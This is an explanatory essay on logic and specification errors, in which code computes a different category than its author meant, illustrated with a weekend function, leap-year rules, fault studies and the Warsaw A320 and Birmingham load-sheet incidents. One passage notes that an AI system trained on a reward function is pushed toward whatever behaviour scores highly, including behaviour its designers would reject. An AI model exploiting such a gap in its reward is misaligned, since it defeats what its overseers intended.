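# When a program computes a different concept from the one its author meant

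## What a program computes and what its author meant

A computer program that sorts things into categories applies the rule in its code. The programmer usually had a category in mind, such as "weekend" or "leap year", and the rule can pick out a slightly different one. The program still runs, and it gives the same answer to the same input every time. Programming teachers call this mistake a logic error or a semantic error. Philosophers of computing discuss it as a question of correctness, meaning what a program has to match to count as right. AI researchers run into it when they train a system to raise a score that only roughly represents what they want.

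A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an output. The function below, written in the programming language Python, takes the number of a day of the week and returns True or False.

```python
def is_weekend(day):
    # True on Saturday and Sunday
    return day >= 5
```

The sign `>=` means "greater than or equal to". The line beginning with `#` is a comment, a note for human readers that Python skips. Suppose the author counts the days from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7. The last line of the function then settles every answer:

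| Day | Input | Answer from the code | Answer the author wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 1 to 4 | False | False |
| Friday | 5 | True | False |
| Saturday | 6 | True | True |
| Sunday | 7 | True | True |

The function classifies Friday as part of the weekend. Deleting the comment and renaming the function `is_workday` would not change its answer for any day. Python's date library can also number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and with that numbering the same line of code is correct for every day of the week.

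The *intended concept* is the category the author had in mind, including cases the author never thought through. The *implemented concept* is the category the code computes. The *extension* of a rule is the set of all inputs that the rule counts as belonging to the category. For the numbers 1 to 7, the extension of the code above is {5, 6, 7}, while the intended extension is {6, 7}. The *disagreement set* is the set of inputs x for which the program's answer P(x) differs from the intended answer I(x), written {x : P(x) ≠ I(x)}. Here it is {5}. Its size alone is a poor guide to the harm it does, because a single input can occur often, as Friday does every week.

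### Categories in code

The idea that a category is a kind of function is older than computers. In 1891 the German logician Gottlob Frege, in *Function and Concept*, defined a concept as "a function whose value is always a truth-value" (true or false). One of his examples is x² = 1. The equation is true when x is −1 or 1 and false when x is 0 or 2, so −1 and 1 fall under the concept "square root of 1", and 0 and 2 do not. Frege compared this with (x + 1)² = 2(x + 1), which looks quite different but is also true only for −1 and 1. The two concepts therefore have the same extension, meaning that the same things fall under both. Likewise, two conditions in code compute the same concept if they always give the same answers, however they are written. `day >= 5` and `day > 4` compute the same concept on whole numbers, but they give different answers for 4.5.

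Frege also wanted concepts to have sharp edges, so that every object either definitely falls under a concept or definitely does not. He even asked for a rule that fixes what "the Sun + 1" stands for. Code meets much of this demand without anyone trying. For example, `is_weekend` returns True for 9, which does not represent any day. People's concepts are rarely so complete, and the author of the function almost certainly had no view about 9. The disagreement set is therefore only as definite as the intention behind the program, and for some inputs it may be hard to say whether there is a disagreement.

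Programmers define sets of values with types as well as with yes/no tests. Types are labels, such as "whole number" or "text", that a language uses to sort its data. In Python's *Type system concepts*, the official specification for these labels, a fully static type (one with no unknown parts) denotes a set of possible values. The type `bool` is the set {True, False}, and one type is a subtype of another exactly when its set lies inside the other's. A refinement type, which MIT's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* covers, adds a yes/no condition to an ordinary type and contains only the values that satisfy it. For example, {ν : int | 1 ≤ ν ≤ 7} contains the seven day numbers, and {ν : int | ν ≥ 5} is the category that `is_weekend` computes for whole numbers.

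A type's name, like a function's, may not constrain what the code does. The documentation of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, gives the example of two classes (templates for objects), `Car` and `Golfer`, that each have a single operation, `drive`. A comment in `Car`'s version reads "hit the gas", and one in `Golfer`'s reads "hit the ball far". TypeScript's type checker, which looks for misused types before a program runs, accepts a Golfer where the code asks for a Car because it compares only the structure of the two classes. According to the documentation, such collisions are uncommon in practice. Java and C# compare declared names and would reject the Golfer. But a checker that uses names still compares declarations only with one another, so it would accept a class called `Car` whose `drive` operation hits a golf ball.

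Users of the programming language Elm have a method for making the two sets match. Elm's *Types as Sets* compares three ways to represent the colour of a traffic light, which in real life has three possible values. Text allows infinitely many values, including typing errors such as "rad" for "red". Three yes/no fields, one per colour, allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, of which five are invalid, such as all three colours at once. A custom type that lists red, yellow and green allows exactly three values. The guide warns that the sets can stop matching as a program changes, and recommends that programmers revisit their types from time to time. The method would help `is_weekend` only a little. A type with exactly seven values would exclude 9, but the function would still misclassify Friday, because Friday is a valid day.

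### Four ways for a program to fail

*Bugs in Programming*, an undated set of UC Irvine course notes, explains programming errors with the example of a lost motorist in San Francisco who asks the way to Portland, Oregon.

A bystander asked for directions might reply in misspelt, unreadable words, or in real words jumbled into a senseless order. Nobody could begin to follow such directions. The equivalent in programming is code that will not compile, meaning the computer cannot translate it into a form it can run. For example, if the colon at the end of the first line of `is_weekend` is missing, Python reports the error and runs none of the code.

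A program crashes when it reaches a grammatical instruction that the computer cannot carry out. In the same way, if the bystander says to keep going for eight hundred miles and the motorist is facing west, the motorist soon reaches the Pacific and has to stop. Division by zero is the standard example. `is_weekend("Friday")` also crashes, because Python cannot rank text against the number 5. *Errors*, a CS Circles lesson from the University of Waterloo, compares such an instruction to being told to eat a piano.

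A program can also run to the end and still break a rule that someone has stated for it. Suppose a colleague adds a test to the weekend program to check that `is_weekend(5)` returns False. The function returns True, so the test fails and shows the colleague exactly where the code conflicts with the rule.

If nobody has written the test, the function runs without crashing and breaks no stated rule, but it answers a different question from the one its author had in mind. In the driving analogy, the driver is facing south, drives the eight hundred miles without incident, and ends up in Tijuana, Mexico. UC Irvine's instructor calls this an intent error and considers it the most insidious category because Python cannot detect it. In Roanoke College's *Semantic Errors*, a page from a programming textbook, the program does what its author told it to do, but "the program you wrote is not the program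 you wanted to write".

Both teaching texts use the same label whether or not the program breaks a written rule. The two cases should be treated separately, because a computer can check output against a written rule. Once the colleague writes the test for Friday, a computer can check a little of what the author intended, and finding the error becomes routine. The puzzle concerns only the program that runs cleanly, breaks no stated rule and answers a different question from the one its author meant.

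Most instances are mundane. Roanoke College's *Runtime Errors* mentions a programmer who forgets to divide by 100 when printing a percentage. O'Reilly's *Debugging* describes an expression that Python evaluates in an order the programmer did not expect. For instance, someone who wants the average of a and b may write `a + b / 2`. Python divides before it adds, so 4 and 6 give 7 instead of 5. The result is right only when a is 0, so almost any test will reveal the mistake to someone who knows what an average is. If a program differs from what its author meant on only one rare input, the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

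Alan Turing (1950) distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion in his reply to the claim that machines never make mistakes. Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine depart from its design. Errors of conclusion arise only when people attach some meaning to the machine's output. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working exactly as designed, and the error appears when a reader takes the marks as a statement of arithmetic. Likewise, when `is_weekend` returns True for 5, the result is a mistake only for someone who reads it as "Friday belongs to the weekend".

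Some cases are hard to classify. Hillel Wayne's *A Short Treatise on Bugs* (Computer Things, 2022) describes a program that stores the length and width of rectangles and passes them, length first, to an outside service. The programmer discovers that the service expects width first. Instead of correcting every call, the programmer swaps the two storage routines, so that setting the length changes the width and vice versa. Every call now passes its values in the right order, provided that nothing else in the program reads the length directly and no other call needs length first. Wayne feels sure that this is still a bug but has trouble explaining why, since nobody can observe any wrong behaviour.

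In the example, the program gives the wrong length for every rectangle that is not a square, but what the service receives is correct for every rectangle. A piece of code can therefore have a large disagreement set while the program that contains it has an empty one. Whether we find a mismatch depends on which of the two functions we compare with the author's intention.

### Specification, verification and validation

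A *specification* is an explicit statement, formal or informal, of what a program must do. *Verification* means showing that a program meets its specification. *Validation* means finding out whether the specification matches what its author meant. An *internal check* takes as input only the program, its statements about itself, and its runs.

A household request from the CS Circles lesson illustrates all four: "Please close the back door so that the bugs don't come in." The specification is that the back door be closed. To verify it, someone checks that the back door is shut. To validate it, someone asks whether shutting the back door keeps the bugs out, and discovers that the front door is open. An internal check, however thorough, is like examining only the back door, its hinges and any note pinned to it, so it would miss the open front door.

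The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Course slides from UC Irvine give both questions, along with formal definitions from Boehm's 1984 article. The formal definition of validation is narrower than the question. It covers only whether the finished software complies with the software requirements, which are usually written down and can themselves be mistaken. The wider sense, in which the written requirements are also open to doubt, applies to `is_weekend` and similar functions.

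The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives an example of written requirements that fail to capture what customers want. Customers want a telephone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it, and block any number that matches. The finished app could meet every one of these requirements. Yet a call centre that changed its number yesterday will still get through, and a family that has inherited an old call-centre number will be blocked. "Number on the blacklist" and "annoying call from a call centre" apply to different calls, and the specification introduced that difference before any code was written.

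A program can compute a different concept from the intended one because the specification doesn't match the author's intention or because the code doesn't match the specification. According to the blogger egdaylight, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification "the Pleasantness Problem", and took the step from specification to program more seriously. Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) describes a program by itself as "no more than half a conjecture", the other half being the specification it is supposed to satisfy. The code of `is_weekend`, for example, is neither right nor wrong until someone says what it should do. But proving that the code satisfies a specification doesn't show that the specification matches what the author meant.

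When a program and a written statement about it disagree, which one must change depends on whether the statement is a specification or a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, for whom a statement is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". In that case the programmer must repair the program. If the statement only describes an existing program, the description is wrong. The essay *Computational Intention* distinguishes the extensional aspect of the relation between program and statement, whether they match, from the intentional aspect, which of them governs the other. The comment in `is_weekend`, "True on Saturday and Sunday", could be either a specification that the code fails to meet or a careless description of correct code.

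This raises two questions. The first is why a program that consistently computes the wrong concept contains no sign of the mistake. The code and the comment of `is_weekend` agree for a week that starts at 0, and neither shows that the author was counting from 1. The second is what happens when people train an AI system on a measurable stand-in for a goal. A reward function, the code that scores a system's behaviour during training, is also a program, and its extension is the behaviour that it scores highly. Training pushes the system towards that behaviour, including any part of it that the designers would have rejected if they had thought of it.

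## How an error in a condition changes the category

The mistake in `is_weekend` is one extra character. With Monday as 1, `day > 5` correctly identifies the weekend, but `day >= 5` also includes Friday. Most categories in code are defined by conditions like this one, yes/no tests that programmers combine with `and`, `or` and `not`. Programmers get conditions wrong in a fairly small number of ways, and the disagreement set for each can be worked out in advance.

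In *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, Kuhn (1998) calculates the disagreement set of a correct condition P and a faulty one P′ as P ⊕ P′, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" (exactly one of the two is true). A test can reveal the error only if its input belongs to this set.

### Errors in a single condition

A boundary error, such as `<=` for `<`, changes the answer only at the boundary. Suppose a museum lets in children under 12 for free and the code tests `age <= 12`. If ages are whole numbers, the code and the museum's rule disagree only at age 12.

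Mixing up `and` and `or` misclassifies every input that meets exactly one of the two conditions, because "A and B" requires both and "A or B" requires at least one. If A and B nearly always go together, the error affects few inputs. If they can never both hold, it affects every input that satisfies either of them.

The museum's sign might read "Free entry for children under 12 and adults over 65". A programmer who copies the sentence writes `age < 12 and age > 65`, and nobody gets in free, because nobody is both. The mistake is easy to miss because "and" on the sign adds a second group of people, while `and` in code adds a second requirement for the same person. The opposite mistake is to write `age >= 12 or age <= 65` for the visitors who pay, which is true of everyone, so everyone pays.

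Python also accepts conditions that leave out a comparison an English speaker would infer. An author might write `title == "Miss" or "Ms"` to check for two titles. Python splits this at the `or` into `title == "Miss"` and the bare text `"Ms"`, and it treats any non-empty text as true in a condition. The second part is therefore always true, so "Mr", "Dr" and "Professor" pass as well. The disagreement set contains every title except "Miss" and "Ms". The correct version repeats the comparison: `title == "Miss" or title == "Ms"`.

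To select everyone whose title is neither Miss nor Ms, a programmer might write `title != "Miss" or title != "Ms"`, where `!=` means "is not equal to". No title equals both, so at least one comparison is always true and the condition selects everyone. The correct condition uses `and`, because the negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B". Writing "not A or not B" instead changes the result only when exactly one of A and B is true, which here happens for "Miss" and "Ms", the two titles the programmer wanted to exclude.

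How many answers a negation error changes depends on how much of the condition it covers. Dropping a `not` in front of a whole condition reverses every answer. Kuhn works through a longer condition, "(p and q) or r", which has eight combinations of true and false. Negating "p and q" changes the answer in the four combinations where r is false. Negating only q changes it in two, where p is true and r is false. Replacing q with r changes it in one, where p and q are true and r is false. Each of these sets lies inside the one before it, so a test that exposes the wrong variable also exposes both negations. In the experiments Kuhn cites, tests caught negated expressions most often and wrong variables least often, which fits this order.

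A programmer can also leave a condition out. If the intended rule is "A and B and C" and the code checks only A and B, it wrongly returns True whenever A and B hold and C fails. Leaving C out of "A or B or C" wrongly excludes the inputs for which only C holds. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, gives a real example. A program displayed the message "Function name required" whenever it looked for a name and found none. The repair added `&& !eap->skip`, which in C means "and the skip flag is off". The two versions disagreed only when the name was missing and the flag was on.

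### Errors in the order of branches

Code often sorts inputs with a chain of branches. Python checks the conditions from top to bottom, runs the first branch whose condition is true and skips the rest. Swapping two neighbouring branches therefore affects only inputs that satisfy both conditions and no earlier one, but it can still leave a category empty. If the museum's code first charges everyone aged 18 or over the adult price, then gives free entry to everyone over 65, the free-entry branch never runs.

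A chain of conditions usually ends in a default branch, `else`, which takes every input that no earlier condition covers, including inputs the author never thought of. In an example from Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008), a function returns one of three codes, for success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The caller handles the fatal error in one branch, and its default branch treats everything else as success, so the disagreement set contains the recoverable error. The set can grow even if the caller doesn't change. If a colleague later adds a fourth code, such as one for a timeout, the default branch will treat that as success too.

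### Leap years

Leap years bring several of these errors together in one short rule. In the Gregorian calendar, which most of the world uses, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year also has to be divisible by 400. In Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, the rule is:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
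```

Any 400 consecutive years contain 100 multiples of 4. Four of them are multiples of 100, and one of those four is also a multiple of 400, so the rule gives 100 − 4 + 1 = 97 leap years. A programmer who remembers only part of it gets a different count:

| Rule in the code | Leap years in 400 | Wrong years from 1600 to 2400 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | 100 | 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200, 2300 |
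| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 96 | 1600, 2000, 2400 |
| Gregorian rule | 97 | none |

The leap-year test "divisible by 4" is wrong for 3 years in every 400. None of those years falls between 1901 and 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, a multiple of 400. The test is therefore correct on every input to a program that handles only those dates. But some programs already need to handle dates past 2100, such as one that forecasts a pension for a child born in 2026.

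A leap-year test that checks only for divisibility by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400. Excluding century years, without also counting those divisible by 400 as leap years, reduces this to one year in 400. That year is 2000, which the simpler test classified correctly, so a programmer who made this change in the 1990s introduced an error for a year that was about to arrive.

A programmer can know the whole leap-year rule and still write one of the wrong versions. Suppose a function first checks for multiples of 4, which it counts as leap years, then multiples of 100, which it doesn't, then multiples of 400, which it does. Any other year defaults to "not a leap year". The branch for 4 also catches every multiple of 100 and 400, so the function computes "divisible by 4". Of the six possible orders of the branches, three compute "divisible by 4" and two wrongly exclude multiples of 400,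 such as 2000. Only the order 400, 100, 4 computes the Gregorian rule.

Forgetting the brackets in `is_leap` doesn't change its result for any year. Python groups `and` before `or`, so `A and (B or C)` and `A and B or C` differ only when C is true and A is false. In `is_leap`, that would require a year divisible by 400 but not by 4, and no such year exists.

All of this assumes the author meant the Gregorian calendar. "Divisible by 4" is the whole rule of the older Julian calendar, which Britain kept until 1752, so a historian dating British letters from before then needs 1700 to be a leap year.

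### Where the errors come from

Ko and Myers (2003), in *Development and Evaluation of a Model of Programming Errors*, tried to link errors to their causes in the programmer's thinking. They define an error as a fragment of a program that does not match the documented specification or the programmer's mental model of it. They attribute errors to breakdowns, a term they take from the psychologist James Reason for failures of knowledge, attention or strategy.

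Their example is a program that sorts a list in increasing order when the specification called for decreasing order. One programmer may have forgotten the specification and sorted the list that way on purpose. Another may have remembered it but misunderstood the sorting algorithm. The code could be identical in both cases, so no one could tell from reading it which mistake the programmer had made.

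Ko and Myers watched seven programmers for 895 minutes as they built animations and a simple Pac-Man game in Alice, a 3D programming system whose drag-and-drop editor prevents syntax errors. They traced 102 errors to 159 breakdowns. About 77% of the breakdowns happened while the programmers were implementing something, 18% while they were debugging, and 4% while they were working out what the program should do. When one participant was changing a complicated logical condition, a lapse of attention in deciding what it should be led to a poor strategy for writing it, and then to two errors. The participant said, "I think it's right, but I can't really tell."

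The percentages are rough because they come from seven people using one unusual language. Ko and Myers could reconstruct only the chains of breakdowns that ended in a failure, so their data would omit any wrong condition that caused no failure during the sessions.

Their survey of earlier research lists many of the errors described above. Spohrer and Soloway found in 1986 that novices writing in Basic had difficulty with negation and extreme values, and sometimes interpreted commands as if they were English. Donald Knuth, an expert programmer, kept a log of his mistakes in writing the typesetting program TeX and had a category for forgotten functions: "I did not remember to do everything I had intended."

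### How often something is missing

Omission seems to be the most common problem in software that has passed its tests, though the figures depend on what one counts. Duraes and colleagues classified 668 faults that developers of 12 open-source programs had repaired after release. Of these, 64% involved missing code, 33% wrong code, and 3% unnecessary code. A missing `if` with the statements under it made up 10% of all faults, a missing `and` clause 8%, and a missing `if` around existing statements 4%. A wrong logical expression in a branch condition, the category closest to a swapped `and` or a misplaced negation, made up 3%.

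Older and narrower counts also found many errors of omission. In *Persistent Software Errors* (1981), Glass examined 200 errors that had surfaced late in two large software projects for military aircraft. Sixty were cases of omitted logic, and 11 were `if` statements with too few conditions (an error could belong to both groups). Kuhn cites a study by Brian Marick in which about half of the faults in bug reports on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, were omissions. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for locating bugs, reports that omissions make up 30% of the faults in Defects4J, a research collection of real faults.

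These samples probably overstate the share of omissions among all the mistakes programmers make, because testing had already removed the errors that are easy to find. They may also miss some omissions. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) describes omissions in requirements and design as well as in coding. Duraes and colleagues assumed that the specifications were correct, so they would not have counted code as faulty if it followed an incomplete specification.

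A more recent sample suggests that missing cases are hard to spot by reading code. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the program is supposed to support, made up 18% of these bugs, and wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 10%. When AI coding agents searched the same projects, the shares among the bugs they reported were 8% and 19%. The best run found only 21% of the maintainers' bugs, though a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real. Paina and colleagues suspect that maintainers tend to notice when a program departs from its description or visibly fails, while agents notice faulty logic. This is plausible because a reader can see a wrong comparison in the code but can overlook a missing case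 unless something else suggests that the case exists.

### Tests that run every line

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests run. An omitted condition has no code to run, so leaving it out doesn't lower coverage. In the example with three return codes, one test with a fatal error and one with a success reach 100% coverage. A test with the recoverable error would expose the bug, but as the Google Testing Blog points out, it adds nothing to the coverage and so looks redundant. A leap-year function that consists of `return year % 4 == 0` reaches full coverage with any single year. Testing 2023 and 2024 produces both possible answers but doesn't reveal that the function wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

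Stricter coverage measures can also miss a forgotten condition. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, defines a measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. For code that checks "A and B", three tests are enough: both true, only A true, and only B true. If the author forgot a third condition, C, the error shows only when A and B are true and C is false, and none of the three tests has to cover that case.

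Random testing finds this error slowly. A hundred years drawn at random from a 400-year cycle have about a 53% chance of including one of the three that the rule "divisible by 4" gets wrong, and years drawn only from 1901 to 2099 have no chance. Even when a test includes one of these years, the tester has to know the right answer to notice the error.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured these two steps separately. They had AI models write both programs and tests, and kept 6,066 faulty programs that were hard to catch. In their terms, a test triggers a fault when the faulty program and a correct reference program give different outputs, so its input lies in the disagreement set. Tests selected for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, and tests selected for branch coverage triggered 38.9%. But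 the tests detected only 1–2%, because their expected answers (the test oracle) were usually wrong or too weak. A model that sees faulty code tends to record what the code does as the right answer. The figures would be higher for ordinary faults, since Hamidi and colleagues discarded the easy ones.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, varied the information given to an AI model that tested other models' code. The other models wrote small functions from short requests, and every one left out some checks on the input. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrote a function to expand a range such as "3-7" into a list of numbers. The function accounted for reversed ranges like "5-1" but crashed with an obscure message on "1-2-3". The testing model worked out the expected answers without looking at the code. It caught 2 of 30 bugs when it had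 only the request and a plan of cases to try, and 27 when it had the specification as a plain paragraph.

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the requests to leave edge cases unstated, which makes a large gap likely. The gap was also large on six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards, such as the checksum in a ten-digit ISBN. Tests based on the specification caught every bug in those tasks, while tests written by a model told to probe edge cases caught 32%. On algorithmic problems whose requests were already complete, the specification made no difference.

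## Two aircraft incidents: wrong tests for "on the ground" and "child"

The tests in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment were good because the specification behind them was good. But a program can meet its specification, pass every test that follows from it, and still classify things wrongly. That seems to have happened on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and again on 21 July 2020, when a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Majorca more than a tonne heavier than its load sheet showed.

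Neither program could observe its category directly. To test for "on the ground", the Airbus software checked for weight on the wheels and for wheel speed. To test for "child", the airline's check-in system used the passenger's title.

### What has to be true besides the code

The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three things that people often run together. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world outside the computer. A specification, S, covers only the events and states that the computer shares with that world, such as switches and sensor readings. Between them stand facts about the world that hold whatever the program does, which Jackson calls E, for environment. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from a paper that Pamela Zave and Jackson published the same year, calls these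 facts domain assumptions. The three fit together if

E, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows by logic from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's example, the customer requires a lift car to stop at the right floor, but the program can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore be "when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off", because a rising car will then stop 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough.

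Suppose that a heavy load makes the car coast only 5 inches. It stops 3.25 inches below the floor, and passengers trip on the step. The program has done everything in S, but the domain assumption has failed. The sensor is on, just as it would be after a perfect stop.

A program can therefore compute the wrong concept because the code does not meet S, because E is false, or because R is not what the customer wanted. Tests derived from S can find only the first kind of error. Domain assumptions that turn out to be false often hold nearly all the time. An American early-warning system relied on one such assumption in 1960, when it identified the rising Moon as missiles.

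Some requirements can't be met by any program on its own. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lifts have no sensor that can tell one passenger from another, so the customer would have to change the lift as well as the software. The account of the joint paper on Zave's website calls the environment the only thing that matters for requirements.

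### Warsaw, 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320 from Frankfurt, arrived with 70 people on board while a storm front was crossing the airport. An A320 slows down on a runway mainly with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. The crew selects the spoilers and reversers, but the aircraft's automatic systems release them only when a test for "on the ground" succeeds, and the crew could not override it.

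Ground spoilers needed one of two conditions:

- compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each
- a wheel speed above 72 knots (133 km/h) on both main landing gears

Reverse thrust needed the first condition. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on how fast the wheels were turning.

The pilot flying banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear landed first. The flight recorder gives this sequence:

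| Seconds after first touchdown | Distance along runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left main gear touches down |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers reach their full angle |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
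| 34 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. A pilot and a passenger died, and the aircraft burned out.

The test for "on the ground" failed for nine seconds while the aircraft was rolling along the runway. The two 6,300 kg loads it required add up to only about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, but the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried most of its weight. The left shock absorber did not compress until the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots. The rule was also circular, because raising the spoilers would have destroyed the lift and pressed the left gear down, but the spoilers could not rise until the left gear was down. The wheel-speed condition could have raised them sooner, since a wheel spins up when it rolls on a runway, but it evidently didn't hold either, because the spoilers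 stayed down.

The rule existed to stop these devices from deploying in flight, which can be deadly. In May 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 after take-off from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

Jackson's scheme shows which part of the reasoning failed. Let G stand for "the aircraft is on the ground" and C for "both shock absorbers are compressed". For reverse thrust, the specification is to permit it exactly when C is true, and the requirement is to permit it exactly when G is true. The requirement follows only if C and G always go together, which amounts to two separate assumptions:

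- **If C, then G.** Only the ground can compress both shock absorbers. This held at Warsaw, and it is the half that protects an aircraft in flight.
- **If G, then C.** An aircraft on the ground always has both shock absorbers compressed. This was false for nine seconds.

A looser rule would make the second assumption more reliable but the first less so. If one compressed shock absorber were enough, the reversers could have started at 770 m. But an aircraft that brushed the runway with one wheel in a gust, as its pilot abandoned the landing, would also count as being on the ground. Wheel speed can mislead in the same way, because wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off. Lowering the 6,300 kg threshold would also make one mistake rarer and the other more common. As long as the sensors measure only load and rotation, the designers have to choose which mistake to make more often, and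 they chose the one that leaves an aircraft on the ground without brakes for a few seconds.

The Polish investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions after warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, rather than on the rule. They listed the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual as factors that affected what the crew did. The crew flew about 20 knots faster than the normal approach speed for the aircraft's weight. Lufthansa's manual allowed this in windshear, but Airbus allowed only 15 extra knots and warned against keeping the extra speed until touchdown.

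The tower last reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but at touchdown there was a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit displays showed the tailwind, but the crew didn't act on it. They could still have abandoned the landing. Water on the runway and worn tyres made it harder to stop, and the aircraft slid on a film of water over the last stretch.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the aircraft could have stopped on the runway if there had been no nine-second delay. Between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway, it slowed by about 1.9 m/s every second. If it had slowed at that rate from its first touchdown, when its ground speed was 170 knots (about 87 m/s), it would have needed 87² / (2 × 1.9), or about 1,990 m, of the 2,030 m available. With the delay but a ground speed of only 130 knots when the left gear came down, it would have needed about 1,180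 m of the remaining 1,275 m.

So on these figures, either a better test or a normal landing speed would have been just enough. But the margins are far too thin to be sure, since the aircraft would have slowed at a different rate in either case.

### The word "touchdown" in the manual

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin analysed the description of the rule in the Flight Crew Operating Manual, from which crews learn how the aircraft behaves. According to the manual, armed ground spoilers extend "at MLG [main landing gear] touch down" if the thrust levers are in the right position. This wording leaves unclear whether one gear is enough, and it omits the 6,300 kg figure. At Warsaw, the bounce of the right gear gave the crew the false impression that both gears were down. A pilot who relied on the manual's wording would then have expected the spoilers to rise at once.

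Ladkin redrew the manual's description as diagrams in which each state is a set of conditions with known values and each arrow is an event that changes them. The diagrams exposed several faults in the text. Some passages left it unclear whether a condition referred to a lever's position or to the act of moving it. Others joined conditions with "and" and "or" without the brackets to show how to group them, although, as Ladkin remarks, pilots are clearly expected to understand such formulas.

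Ladkin's remedy for words like "touchdown" is to list every variable in the description, pick out those that represent something in the outside world, and add a second variable for the sensed value of each. "Main gear touchdown" is then paired with "sensed main gear touchdown", so a reader can see that the two might differ. Eight of the manual's variables represented the outside world, or six after Ladkin removed duplicates.

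This modest change would not have stopped the aircraft any sooner, but it makes the domain assumption explicit, so a pilot or an engineer can question it. Ladkin says that, "expressed crudely", the sensors did not detect that the plane was on the runway. It might be more exact to say that the readings were correct. The left shock absorber was not compressed, and the mistake was to treat that as meaning the plane was in the air.

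It is unclear what the designers intended for a landing on one leg. They may have decided that the spoilers should stay down until the other leg touched down. In that case the software computed their concept exactly, and the concept it failed to match was the pilots'. If they never considered a long roll on one leg, their concept may not have settled whether the aircraft was on the ground during those nine seconds. The accident findings describe the rule and criticize its effects, but they don't establish which of these is true.

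### Birmingham, 2020

The second incident involved a much simpler test, and nobody was hurt. Before each flight, an airline draws up a load sheet with the aircraft's weight, which the pilots use to calculate take-off thrust and speeds. Airlines don't weigh passengers, so they use standard weights, which in this case were 69 kg for a woman and 35 kg for a child.

The airline had upgraded its reservation system while its flights were suspended for several months because of Covid-19. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, or AAIB (2021), found that the new system checked in any woman with the title "Miss" as a child. Programmers had written it in another country, where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" means a woman. On the 21 July flight, the error affected 38 of the 187 passengers, and the load sheet understated the aircraft's weight by 1,244 kg.

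The stated error of 1,244 kg does not quite match the other figures. Each woman counted as a child removes 69 − 35 = 34 kg, so 38 women would remove 1,292 kg, which is 48 kg more. The AAIB does not explain the difference. A miscount of the women cannot account for it alone, because 1,244 is not a multiple of 34.

In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the load sheet count every woman at 69 kg. The specification appears to have been to count any passenger titled "Miss" as a child. This would meet the requirement only if all passengers with that title were children, which was a reasonable assumption where the programmers worked but false in Britain. Jackson warns that everyday terms such as "flight" can be hard to pin down (is a cancelled flight a flight?), and recommends building descriptions only from things that people can recognize reliably. A title is easy to read off a booking,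 which may be why it looked like a safe choice, but its meaning depends on the country.

The AAIB calls the error a simple flaw in the programming, but it does not establish where the assumption that "Miss" means a child came from. A written specification may have stated it, or may have given only the weights and left the programmers to decide which passengers were children.

The airline had chances to find the problem before any aircraft flew. In training meetings in February 2020, people discussed the titles used in different markets, but not the link between a title and a weight. The acceptance tests, in which the system's future users try it out, gave the expected results but included no scenario about titles. The disagreement set was large, about a fifth of the passengers on the flight in question, but the tests covered none of it.

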